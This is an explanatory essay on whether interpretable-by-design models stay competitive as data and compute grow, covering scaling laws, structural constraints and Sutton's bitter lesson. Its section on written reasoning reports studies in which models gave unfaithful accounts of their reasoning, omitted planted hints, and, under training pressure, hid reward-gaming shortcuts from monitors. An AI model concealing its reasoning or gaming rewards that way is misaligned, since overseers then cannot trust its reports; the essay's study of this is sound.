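# Does interpretability by design stay competitive as data and compute grow?

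## What interpretability by design is, and how it differs from structure

Interpretability by design means building a machine-learning model so that a person can read part of how it works. Most current models cannot be read this way. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and many new weather forecasts, is a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. During training, an algorithm sets the numbers in the network, called weights or parameters, by adjusting them little by little to lower a measure of error called the loss. People choose the data and the training procedure but not the weights, and a large model has billions of them, so even its makers cannot tell by inspecting it why it gave one answer rather than another.

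Statisticians were fitting readable models, equations short enough to print, long before anyone trained a large network. Modern descendants of those equations include river models with learned parts, image classifiers that predict through a layer of named features, and language models with most of their connections set to zero. Readable models appeal most where someone has to check a decision before acting on it, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than for explanations of opaque ones. But every restriction rules out some functions that the model could otherwise have learned, and with enough data an unrestricted model may learn a better one. Do readable models stay competitive as data and compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) grow, or does imposed structure help only when data are scarce?

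### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

A model is interpretable by design if its builders made it so that a person can read a stated part of its computation directly, without a separate explanation fitted after training. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method applied to an opaque model after it has been trained. Two popular post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the inputs slightly, record how the output changes, and estimate from this how much each input contributed. A more recent tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to express the original model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features.

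A second method used to explain a model can be wrong about it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), calls this the fidelity gap. LIME fits a simple stand-in model around one input, and a sparse autoencoder reproduces the internal activity with some error, so neither gives the model's actual computation. Methods that change one component inside the network and measure the effect are more trustworthy on single behaviours, but their findings are so fine-grained that together they rarely explain the whole model.

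Gao and colleagues distinguish the two routes by asking whether the readable components lie on the "critical computation path", so that modifying them directly alters the output. A coefficient in a printed equation passes this test because changing it changes the prediction, while a SHAP score fails because removing it leaves the prediction unchanged.

The words "a stated part" in the definition matter because few models are readable all the way through. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of networks, treats interpretability as a spectrum rather than a yes-or-no property. Calling a model interpretable is therefore incomplete without specifying which part a person can read.

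### Structure, soft and hard

Imposed structure is any restriction on what a model can compute, or on what training rewards it for computing, whether or not the restriction makes the model readable. A soft constraint is structure in the form of a penalty in the training loss:

L_total = L_data + λ·L_penalty

Here L_data measures the error on the data, L_penalty measures how badly the model breaks the rule, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training will favor breaking the rule wherever doing so reduces the data error by more than it increases the weighted penalty. A hard constraint is built into the architecture, the fixed layout of the computation, so no choice of weights can break it. Suppose a model predicts the vote shares of five parties. If its last step divides five positive scores by their sum, the shares add up to one on every input, including inputs unlike the training data.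 A penalty on the deviation from one would make the sum roughly right on inputs similar to the training data, but would not guarantee it on others.

Neither kind of constraint requires that a person be able to read the model. Structure and readability are easy to confuse because the classic readable models, such as a regression with four coefficients, have plenty of both.

### Five models and what a person can read in them

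Suppose a physics-informed network predicts the temperature u at position x and time t in a metal rod with a flame at one end. Its designers know that heat in the rod obeys ∂u/∂t = κ·∂²u/∂x², where κ depends on the metal, so they add a soft constraint to the loss that penalizes any difference between the two sides. The equation is readable, but the network's weights are as opaque as those of any other network of that size. The trained network doesn't use the equation to make predictions, so deleting the equation after training would leave every output unchanged. By the test of the critical computation path, this model is structured but hardly interpretable. In some variants, training also estimates κ from the data, which gives one number with a physical meaning, but that number isn't on the path either.

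A rotation-equivariant network carries a much stricter constraint. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. For a network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, this means f(Rx) = R·f(x) for every rotation R, so rotating the molecule by ninety degrees also rotates the predicted forces by ninety degrees. The architecture guarantees this whatever the weights are. A chemist can rely on the guarantee, but the network's internal computation remains opaque, and the guarantee doesn't explain why a particular atom gets a particular force.

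A hybrid river model is a structured hybrid, which joins explicit equations to learned components and trains them together. The equations keep a budget for each store of water in a valley, such as the snow, the soil and the groundwater. For the soil, the budget might be dS/dt = P − E − Q, where S is the water stored, P is the rain and meltwater that arrives, E is the water that evaporates and Q is the water that drains towards the river. A neural network supplies the parameters, such as how fast the soil drains. A hydrologist can look up how much water the model holds as snow on the first of March and compare that with a measurement, and the model does use these stores and flows to compute the predicted river level. But the hydrologist can't see why the network assigned the valley a particular drainage rate.

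In a concept bottleneck, predictions must pass through a layer whose units stand for concepts with human names. For example, a bird classifier scores a photograph for features such as wing colour and beak shape, then computes the species from those scores alone. A person can follow that final step if it is a simple weighted sum. But the step from pixels to "red wing" is an ordinary opaque network, so a person cannot see what in the picture produced the score. Some builders also add a side channel, which lets unnamed information reach the prediction without passing through the concept layer. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrids as interpretable designs, but caution that they give up some fidelity for capability.

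Only the additive model is readable throughout. Its formula is F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, a constant plus one curve for each input. To see how a ten-input model predicts bicycle rentals, a reader can print the ten curves, look up the value for each input, such as temperature or hour, and add these values to the constant by hand. This works even if each curve comes from a small neural network, because a graph can fully show a function of one variable. However, the effect of temperature cannot depend on the hour unless the builder adds terms for pairs of inputs. The curves also show only what the model computes, which doesn't establish whether the weather causes the rentals.

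Among these five, the amount of structure poorly predicts how much a person can read. The equivariant network, for example, has a constraint it cannot violate but no part that a person can read.

Structure can also fail to make a model readable even when that is its only purpose. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, was a 2022 attempt to make each neuron in a language model stand for one thing. Ordinary neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features of the text. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight, a positive share that grows exponentially with the value. With three neurons at 4, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.64, 0.045 and 0.045, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 80 to 1. This increased the number of neurons with a single recognisable meaning. But as Barez and colleagues recount in their survey, the suppressed neurons still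 carried many features at small values, and a later rescaling step (layer normalisation) could amplify them again. Part of the computation therefore remained unreadable, even though SoLU applied the constraint as designed.

### Written reasoning, a borderline case

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and anyone who knows the language can read it. Does that make the model interpretable by design?

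Written step-by-step reasoning has some claim to being interpretable by design, because a language model computes each new word from the words before it, including those it has just produced, so the written steps lie on a path to the answer. Models also get more questions right when they write out their steps, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about a newer technique for turning internal activity into sentences, traces the trust in such text to this improvement. However, the same network can also work towards the answer inside its layers, directly from the question, so the written steps resemble a concept bottleneck with a very wide side channel. When experimenters cut the chain short or planted errors in it, the answer often stayed the same.

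Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what a chain of thought needs to count as a faithful explanation. Replacing any step with its negation must change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on some other cause, and the text must disclose every critical cause. They also list sound reasoning but treat it more loosely, since a faithful report of bad reasoning is still faithful.

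Experimenters have caught existing models failing these conditions. One study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model did part of the calculation with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked for its method, it described schoolbook addition, digit by digit with a carry, and did not mention the table. Other researchers slipped an answer into the prompt as a hint. According to figures collected by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, though the hint usually determined the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

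Researchers dispute how much the hint tests prove. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They have a point, because any short text leaves things out, and leaving out one cause is a smaller fault than inventing another. But a reader who sees only the chain cannot tell which omissions are harmless, so the chain still does not work as a readable computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% still based part of their method or safety case on the written steps as an account of the internal computation. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

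Written reasoning can also become less informative while the model goes on learning, as happened in a training run at Google. Google analysed this existing run to estimate what happens when training acts on the written reasoning itself. It measured how often the model mentioned its shortcuts, which are solutions that earn the reward without doing the task properly. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, the vocabulary of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without what Google calls "thought visibility", mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the written reasoning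 caused the decline. The run was small, was not part of producing any released model, and tested training pressure rather than size. Still, the link between the text and the behaviour weakened even though the architecture and the language of the text stayed the same.

Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees the link between its written reasoning and its answer, and designers may weaken that link further. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". The term generally means running the same layers over the internal state several times before producing the next word, so that more of the computation leaves no text. Written reasoning is useful evidence about a model, and a monitor that reads it will catch some misbehaviour. But it does not count as interpretability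 by design, because nobody has built these models so that the readable steps are the ones that produce the answer.

### What would count as evidence about scale

Researchers can test whether structure stays competitive at scale by training constrained and unconstrained models on growing budgets and comparing their losses, usually with fitted curves called scaling laws. If equivariant networks had lower losses at every budget, that would be evidence that structure stays competitive, but not that readability does, because even small equivariant networks aren't readable.

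A larger model needs a separate test of whether a person can still read the stated part and whether its meaning still matches its label. The model may fail this test even if its loss stays competitive. For example, the curves of an additive model with ten inputs fit on a few sheets of paper, but a model with ten thousand inputs has too many curves for a person to realistically look at them all, even though it follows the same formula.

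Gao and colleagues sort attempts to make language models interpretable by design into five families. Functional transparency builds the model from operations with a clear mathematical meaning, as additive models do. Concept alignment ties internal units to named concepts. Representational decomposability keeps different factors of meaning in separate parts of the internal representation. Explicit modularization sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks. Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard network to leave most of its connections or activations unused.

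According to the survey, large models can have a readable internal structure and remain competitive, but sparsity does not guarantee that what remains has a clear meaning. The survey also lists as an open problem that researchers have tried most of these architectures only at small or moderate scale.

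## What staying competitive means

A scaling law for models trained with different amounts of compute usually takes the form

L(C) = E + F·C^(−γ)

where L(C) is the lowest loss a model reaches with compute C. The floor E is the loss that remains however large C becomes. Part of the floor belongs to the task itself, since no model can predict every next word of a text. The second term is the reducible loss, whose height depends on F and whose rate of decline depends on the exponent γ. If γ is 0.25, ten thousand times more compute cuts the reducible loss to a tenth. If γ is 0.05, the same increase cuts it by only about 37%.

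The same form works with the number of training examples or parameters in place of compute. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35.

### Offset, exponent and floor

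A constraint can change any of the three numbers. Suppose an unconstrained model has a loss of C^(−0.25), where C is compute in multiples of a small starting budget, and three constrained models each differ from it in one way. The first has an offset that makes its loss 1.5 times as high at every budget. The second has an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.25. The third has an added floor of 0.05. The table gives each constrained model's compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute it needs to reach the unconstrained model's loss.

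| Unconstrained model's compute | Offset of 1.5 | Exponent of 0.20 | Floor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 10 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 32 | no amount is enough |

At the smallest budget, the model with the offset looks worst and the model with the floor looks best, but at the largest budget the order is reversed. A model with an offset needs the same multiple of the unconstrained model's budget to match its loss at every scale, so it never falls further behind, although five times a large budget may still be more than anyone will spend. With a worse exponent, that multiple keeps growing. With a higher floor, it grows until the unconstrained model's loss drops below the floor, after which the constrained model can't catch up.

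When two models share an exponent and have no floor, the multiplier follows from the ratio of their losses. Let the constrained model's loss be r times the other's at equal compute. To match the loss that the unconstrained model reaches with C, it needs a budget C′ for which r·F·C′^(−γ) = F·C^(−γ). Cancelling F and rearranging gives

C′/C = r^(1/γ)

If the exponent γ is 0.05, a model with a 5% higher loss needs 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the compute to catch up. If γ is 0.25, a model with twice the loss needs 2⁴, or 16, times the compute. So we learn little from a report that a readable model came "within 5%" of its rival until we know the exponent.

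If the loss has a floor, r has to be the ratio of the reducible losses (the parts above the floor), which can change the multiplier a lot. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the compute exponent for the reducible loss of current language models at about 1/6. Suppose the floor is 1.7, the baseline reaches 2.0 and a constrained model reaches 2.1. The constrained model's total loss is again only 5% higher, but its reducible loss is 0.4 instead of 0.3, so the multiplier is (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6.

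### When a constraint adds a floor

Whether a constraint raises the error floor depends on whether the true function satisfies it. Statisticians divide a model's avoidable error into two parts. Approximation error is what would remain if the model had unlimited data and found the best function it can represent. A constraint that excludes the true function adds to this error. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find that best function. A constraint usually reduces this error because it leaves fewer functions to choose between.

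Suppose that after n training examples a constrained model has an error of 0.02 + 10/n and an unconstrained model has an error of 100/n. With 1,000 examples the constrained model is more accurate, with an error of 0.03 against 0.1. The errors are equal when 90/n = 0.02, or n = 4,500. Beyond that the constrained model has the higher error, and with 100,000 examples its error is about twenty times that of the unconstrained model.

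If the constraint is exactly true, the 0.02 term disappears, and the constrained model's error is 10/n, against 100/n for the unconstrained model. The constrained model therefore has a tenth of the error at every n, but the absolute gap shrinks from 0.09 at a thousand examples to 0.00009 at a million.

The claim that structure "helps only with little data" could describe either case. On ordinary axes, both show a wide gap with little data that nearly closes as data grows. On logarithmic axes, the first pair of curves crosses, while the second pair runs parallel. The first case is a reason to drop the constraint once there is enough data. In the second, dropping it always multiplies the error by ten, so whether to keep it depends on whether errors that small still matter.

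The 1/n terms have some theoretical support. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) argues that once data are plentiful, a model of fixed size approaches its limiting loss with a correction proportional to 1/n, whatever its architecture. In practice, error can fall more slowly. When Hestness and colleagues trained translation networks of two fixed sizes on increasing amounts of text, the error followed a power law plus a constant, as in the example, but with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 rather than 1. The constant is the error that remains once a network has used up its capacity, so limited size acted as a constraint with a floor.

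The more slowly the unconstrained model learns, the more data it needs to overtake the constrained one. If its error in the example were n^(−0.25), it would not catch up until n = 50⁴, or 6.25 million, instead of 4,500. In a field with fifty thousand examples, it would never catch up, even though the constraint is slightly false.

### Can an architecture change the exponent?

For some years, the evidence suggested that a model's design could hardly change how quickly its error fell as data grew. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and training methods lowered the error curve without making it steeper. If that held generally, a constraint that was true or nearly true of the data would only raise or lower error by a fixed factor.

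Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offered an explanation. An image may have a million pixels, but the variations that matter for a task lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. A network with N parameters in effect cuts this surface into about N cells and fits a linear function within each. Each cell then has a side s of about N^(−1/d). A linear function misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and

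L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Progress is slow when d is large because halving the side of each cell takes 2^d times as many parameters. On this account, d depends mainly on the data and the task, so different architectures should have similar exponents.

The prediction fitted well when Sharma and Kaplan generated artificial data with a known number of dimensions, d. It fitted language models less well, where the measured exponent implied a d of about 53 but direct estimates gave at least 90. The theory only says that the exponent should be at least 4/d, so this result is consistent with it but is weak support. Bahri and colleagues derived a similar rule for the amount of data. In their experiments, switching to different images changed the exponent strongly, while merging the labels into broader classes did not.

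The same theory allows an exception, because an architecture that lowers d would gain more and more as it grew. Building in a known symmetry is an obvious way to lower d, since a network that already treats all orientations alike doesn't have to learn them separately. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021), Elesedy and Zaidi prove that when the target has the symmetry and inputs are equally likely in every orientation, averaging a model's predictions over the symmetry lowers its expected squared error, unless the model was already symmetric. The constraint removes estimation error and adds no approximation error. For kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training examples, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) prove that a finite set of k symmetries acts roughly like k times as much data, which is an offset. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation,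 also lowers the dimension and so improves the exponent.

Lowering the dimension may not help much, though. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes three of them. If d included every coordinate, 4/d would rise only from 0.067 to 0.070. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured far larger differences and concluded that symmetry probably does more than reduce the dimension.

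Researchers disagree about whether architecture can change the scaling exponents of language models. Liu and Gore argue that the exponents come from features all current models share, such as the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities, and that changing the architecture moves only the coefficients. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They copied a network's middle layers partway through training, so that it grew deeper as it learned. They also rescaled the signal between blocks of layers and fed an earlier block's output back in. A standard network needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the result at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰, and this rising multiplier suggests a better exponent. Making the standard network deeper gave a constant multiplier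 of 1.08, which indicates a change only in the coefficient.

The measurement seems stronger to me than the argument against it, which comes from a position paper that calls for more verification. But the effect is small. Chen and colleagues project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, the budget of a large modern model, which is a long extrapolation from curves fitted between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. None of these changes was meant to make the network readable, but they suggest that a readable model's exponent has to be measured rather than assumed to equal the baseline's.

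### What a fair comparison needs

A constrained model should be compared with a matched baseline, an unconstrained model given the same data, compute and tuning effort. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified networks with settings chosen for the standard network, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Readable models can easily be underrated in this way, because engineers have spent years tuning the standard architectures. The opposite mistake is to tune a new readable model carefully and compare it with an off-the-shelf baseline.

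Compute also needs to be measured in two ways, by arithmetic operations and by training time. Most scaling studies count operations, which don't depend on the hardware, but structured models often use many small operations that run slowly on current chips. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that two models with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time. A slowdown that large would cancel most of a sixteenfold multiplier. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh avoided the problem by training every model on identical hardware and fitting one curve to operations and another to hours of chip time.

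A comparison at a single compute budget cannot show whether an interpretable model stays competitive, because an offset, a worse exponent and a higher floor can all produce the same gap at that budget, as the table above shows. Comparisons across several budgets also depend on what else grows with compute. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a survey of how learning systems change scaling laws, recommends that comparisons specify how data, compute and training time vary together.

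Weight sharing, for example, was a small handicap when data grew with compute but an increasing advantage when data was fixed. Chen and colleagues also tested recurrent depth, a hard constraint that makes every pass through the repeated layers use the same weights. With fresh text throughout, sharing weights took 6% to 16% more compute than giving each pass its own, and this penalty did not grow with scale. They then limited the data to 100 million tokens (word pieces), repeated it ten times, and let compute grow. The best number of passes rose from about one to about seven, and adding passes matched the best result from enlarging the network while using 2.2 times less compute. The looped networks are no easier to interpret, so this result is only about a constraint on structure.

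Finally, a fair comparison includes tests outside the range of the training data. A larger dataset may not help there, because more examples from ordinary conditions contain little information about unusual ones. An unconstrained model's error can fall towards zero on familiar inputs and stay high on unfamiliar ones. A constraint that holds everywhere remains useful on unfamiliar inputs, but one that holds only under ordinary conditions could do more harm than good there.

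The fitted curve also needs to be tested beyond the budgets used to fit it. Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest of those budgets, and its loss was 0.03 lower than the curve predicted. This supports the curve for the growing network, but a single run can't establish how far the advantage over the standard network extends.

### Accuracy can survive while readability is lost

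A model with a competitive loss can still grow too large to read, like the additive model with ten thousand inputs. A decision tree can too. It sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, with each answer determining the next question, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree with eight leaves fits on an index card, but one with a million leaves, printed at fifty to a page, would fill 20,000 pages. A reader could still follow a single prediction, which takes about twenty questions if the tree is balanced, but could no longer say what the tree does in general.

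There was some reason to hope that larger networks would become easier to read without being designed for it, because they have more units and could give each feature its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about one million to 400 million images. For each randomly chosen unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

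With natural images as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and some of the newest were harder. The 80% figure is also inflated, because the new images were the most extreme ones available. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, people's accuracy dropped sharply.

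Later work found a flaw in the test. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated it for two models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they scored 60% for one model and about 54% for the other, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores of 83% and 80% reverses the ranking of the two models. Small differences between models in the 2023 study therefore mean little, but the correction does not show that scale helps.

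Colin and colleagues then built a new test without the flaw. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six image models and asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new picture, or to describe it in words. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, features from a model trained on labelled images scored 86, while those from four newer general-purpose models of matching size scored between 71 and 80. They found no significant correlation between readability and performance and conclude that the two are largely independent, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlations for image classification and for outlining objects were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. However, the larger of the two models trained on labelled images scored higher than the smaller, 86 to 80, so size in itself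 did not obviously reduce readability.

Other results are also mixed. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) bases the finding in its title on eleven models and five post-hoc methods. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. By its automated measures, the smaller and weaker convolutional networks, an older type of image model, were usually the less interpretable ones.

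All these studies used post-hoc explanations to examine opaque networks. They give little reason to expect such networks to become readable as they grow, but they don't test whether a network designed to be readable stays that way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for language models with named concepts.

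## The bitter lesson, premise by premise

Much of the case against building human knowledge into models goes back to a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Richard Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and he attributed this to the falling price of computation. Sutton argued that when computation is fixed, adding knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to make progress. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it win.

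Sutton gives four cases. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves, a method called self-play. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost a 1970s competition to statistical models that did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers stopped hand-designing detectors for edges and other features and let neural networks learn them.

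He concludes from these cases that building in what researchers know helps in the short term, but progress then levels off or even stalls, and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning. He advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and recommends building in only the methods that can discover such things.

The essay does not discuss interpretability. Turning it into an argument against interpretability by design takes one more premise, the fourth in this list:

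1. Compute keeps getting cheaper.
2. General methods turn more compute into better performance without reaching a plateau.
3. Built-in human knowledge helps early, then plateaus or obstructs further progress.
4. Transparent structure is built-in human knowledge.

Therefore, models with transparent structure fall behind as compute grows.

### Will compute keep getting cheaper?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power per chip, was running out. He reported that some chip designers now put the doubling time at twenty years instead of one. He also objected to the power consumption, since the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs 20.

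In his own reply, Michael Nielsen, a physicist and self-described outsider, agreed that Moore's law was fading but expected it to fade slowly. He guessed that computing power per dollar might still grow a millionfold over a few decades, through specialised chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions. He also expected many organisations to start paying millions to train a single network, which has since happened.

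The historical record supports Sutton here. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes at least half of the improvement in each to computing power. That share includes the algorithmic changes needed to use the extra power, so it counts some human ingenuity as compute.

However, cheaper compute does not bring more data. A hydrologist with forty years of daily measurements from one river may be able to afford a thousand times more computation in ten years, but will have only fifty years of measurements.

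### Do general methods avoid a plateau?

Brooks's best-known objection is that the successful general methods contain a good deal of human design. People designed convolution, which Sutton mentions as one of the few notions left in modern vision systems. It applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, so a network can recognise a stop sign wherever it appears. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and label the images, and he called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

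His example is now dated. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn which patches to compare, with far fewer built-in assumptions about images. Nottingham writes in *the bitter lesson six years on* that they overtook convolutional networks once researchers trained them on more than 300 million images. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced convolution.

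The wider point behind the example still holds. Countless functions fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others, to predict anything new. A "general" method is therefore one whose inductive bias happens to suit many tasks. People still find such methods largely by trial and error, as *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) acknowledges. Sutton now says something similar. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* (2025) why current models generalise as well as they do, he credited the researchers, who try out representations until one works. He said that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, "will not make you generalize well."

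A shortage of data is a more serious problem for this premise than hidden design. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of several sizes to judge chess moves. With only 10,000 games to learn from, networks of seven million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games the problem disappeared. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues more generally that returns on compute depend on the task, and that on some tasks a larger model merely overfits sooner. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, also cites Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio against Sutton. In their view, reliable prediction outside the training conditions needs built-in assumptions that scale does not supply.

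Sutton responds to the shortage by saying that a program can produce its own data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so more compute meant more games. But this works because the rules are short, exact and known in advance, so a computer can generate unlimited legal positions and determine who won. Medicine has no such rules, and a doctor cannot try a treatment on the same patient a million times. General methods can avoid a plateau where data are abundant or a computer can generate correct data, but the premise is doubtful elsewhere.

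### Does built-in knowledge always stop helping?

The knowledge built into the losing methods in Sutton's four cases was only partly true. A rule about how much a rook is worth holds in most positions but fails in some. A hand-designed image feature keeps some of the information in a picture and discards the rest. Such rules act like the slightly false constraint in the previous section's worked example, which left an error that no amount of data could remove. Sutton's cases are good evidence that approximate rules lose in the end, but they provide little evidence about constraints that are exactly true.

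Sutton nevertheless lists symmetries among the things not to build in, though some symmetries of physics are exact as far as anyone knows. Nielsen quotes two researchers who disagree with Sutton on this. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that some problems in lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of particles on a grid of points, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when the symmetries are enforced. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind thought that the lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. These were remarks on Twitter, not experiments, but the distinction between exact and weak knowledge is the right one. An early commenter on Brooks's post wrote that a constraint should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones.

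A defender of the premise can reply that even a true constraint has drawbacks. It may run slowly on current chips or make the network harder to train, and some developers of protein-structure models have dropped a built-in symmetry without making the models worse. It also takes effort to build in, and as Sutton writes, "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other." These drawbacks depend on hardware and tools, so they could shrink, whereas an error caused by a false rule lasts as long as the rule does.

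Some newer evidence supports Sutton on approximate rules. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes language models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The developers had to add a hand-designed reward to get the 104-billion-parameter model to lay out its work and check its own answers, but the one-trillion-parameter model did both without it. This fits the claim that hand-built help stops mattering, although two model sizes are too few to show the shape of the trend, and a redundant reward isn't necessarily harmful. The reward also encoded advice on how to think, the kind of knowledge Sutton distrusts most, rather than a fact about the problems being solved.

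Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything built like AlphaZero on 1997 hardware, in which case someone who wanted to win that year was right to use human knowledge. He also points out that Sutton's examples all come from AI. Outside AI, programmers write operating systems and pocket calculators by hand, and better mathematics has contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large numbers.

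### Is transparent structure built-in knowledge?

Some readable models do contain human knowledge. A river model has the conservation of water built in, and a bird classifier with a layer of named features reflects someone's opinion about which features matter. If that opinion is incomplete, the essay's warning applies to it.

The builders of a sparse language model, by contrast, require most of its weights to be zero, but training determines which ones are nonzero. That requirement contains no facts about grammar or anything else people write about. Similarly, when an algorithm discovers a concept and a person names it afterwards, the concept was not built in. Sutton wants systems that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a sparse network meets that standard as well as a dense one does.

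Additive models fall in between. They assume that the inputs do not interact, which is a claim about the world and is often false. But the builder does not need to know anything about the shape of the curves.

None of this proves that sparse or additive models will keep up. A preference for a readable form is still an inductive bias, and it may suit the task badly. If good predictions of text depend on millions of weak interactions, a network with few connections will miss many of them however it was trained. But we can't infer from Sutton's history that these models will fall behind, because his examples show learned methods outperforming hand-coded expertise, and none of them tested learned sparsity.

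### Chess engines, with and without search

Chess, Sutton's first example, is a hard case for both sides because Deep Blue won with both massive search and a great deal of human chess knowledge. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, but Nielsen points out that it evaluated them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from experts studying the games its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

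In the decades since, engine builders have removed much of that knowledge but kept the search. Stockfish, an open-source program usually considered the strongest engine, uses alpha-beta search. It works through possible moves and replies, skips branches that cannot affect the choice, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. For years, people wrote that function by hand. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to evaluate positions, efficient enough to run on an ordinary processor. It typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. Version 16.1, released in 2024, removed the handwritten evaluation entirely.

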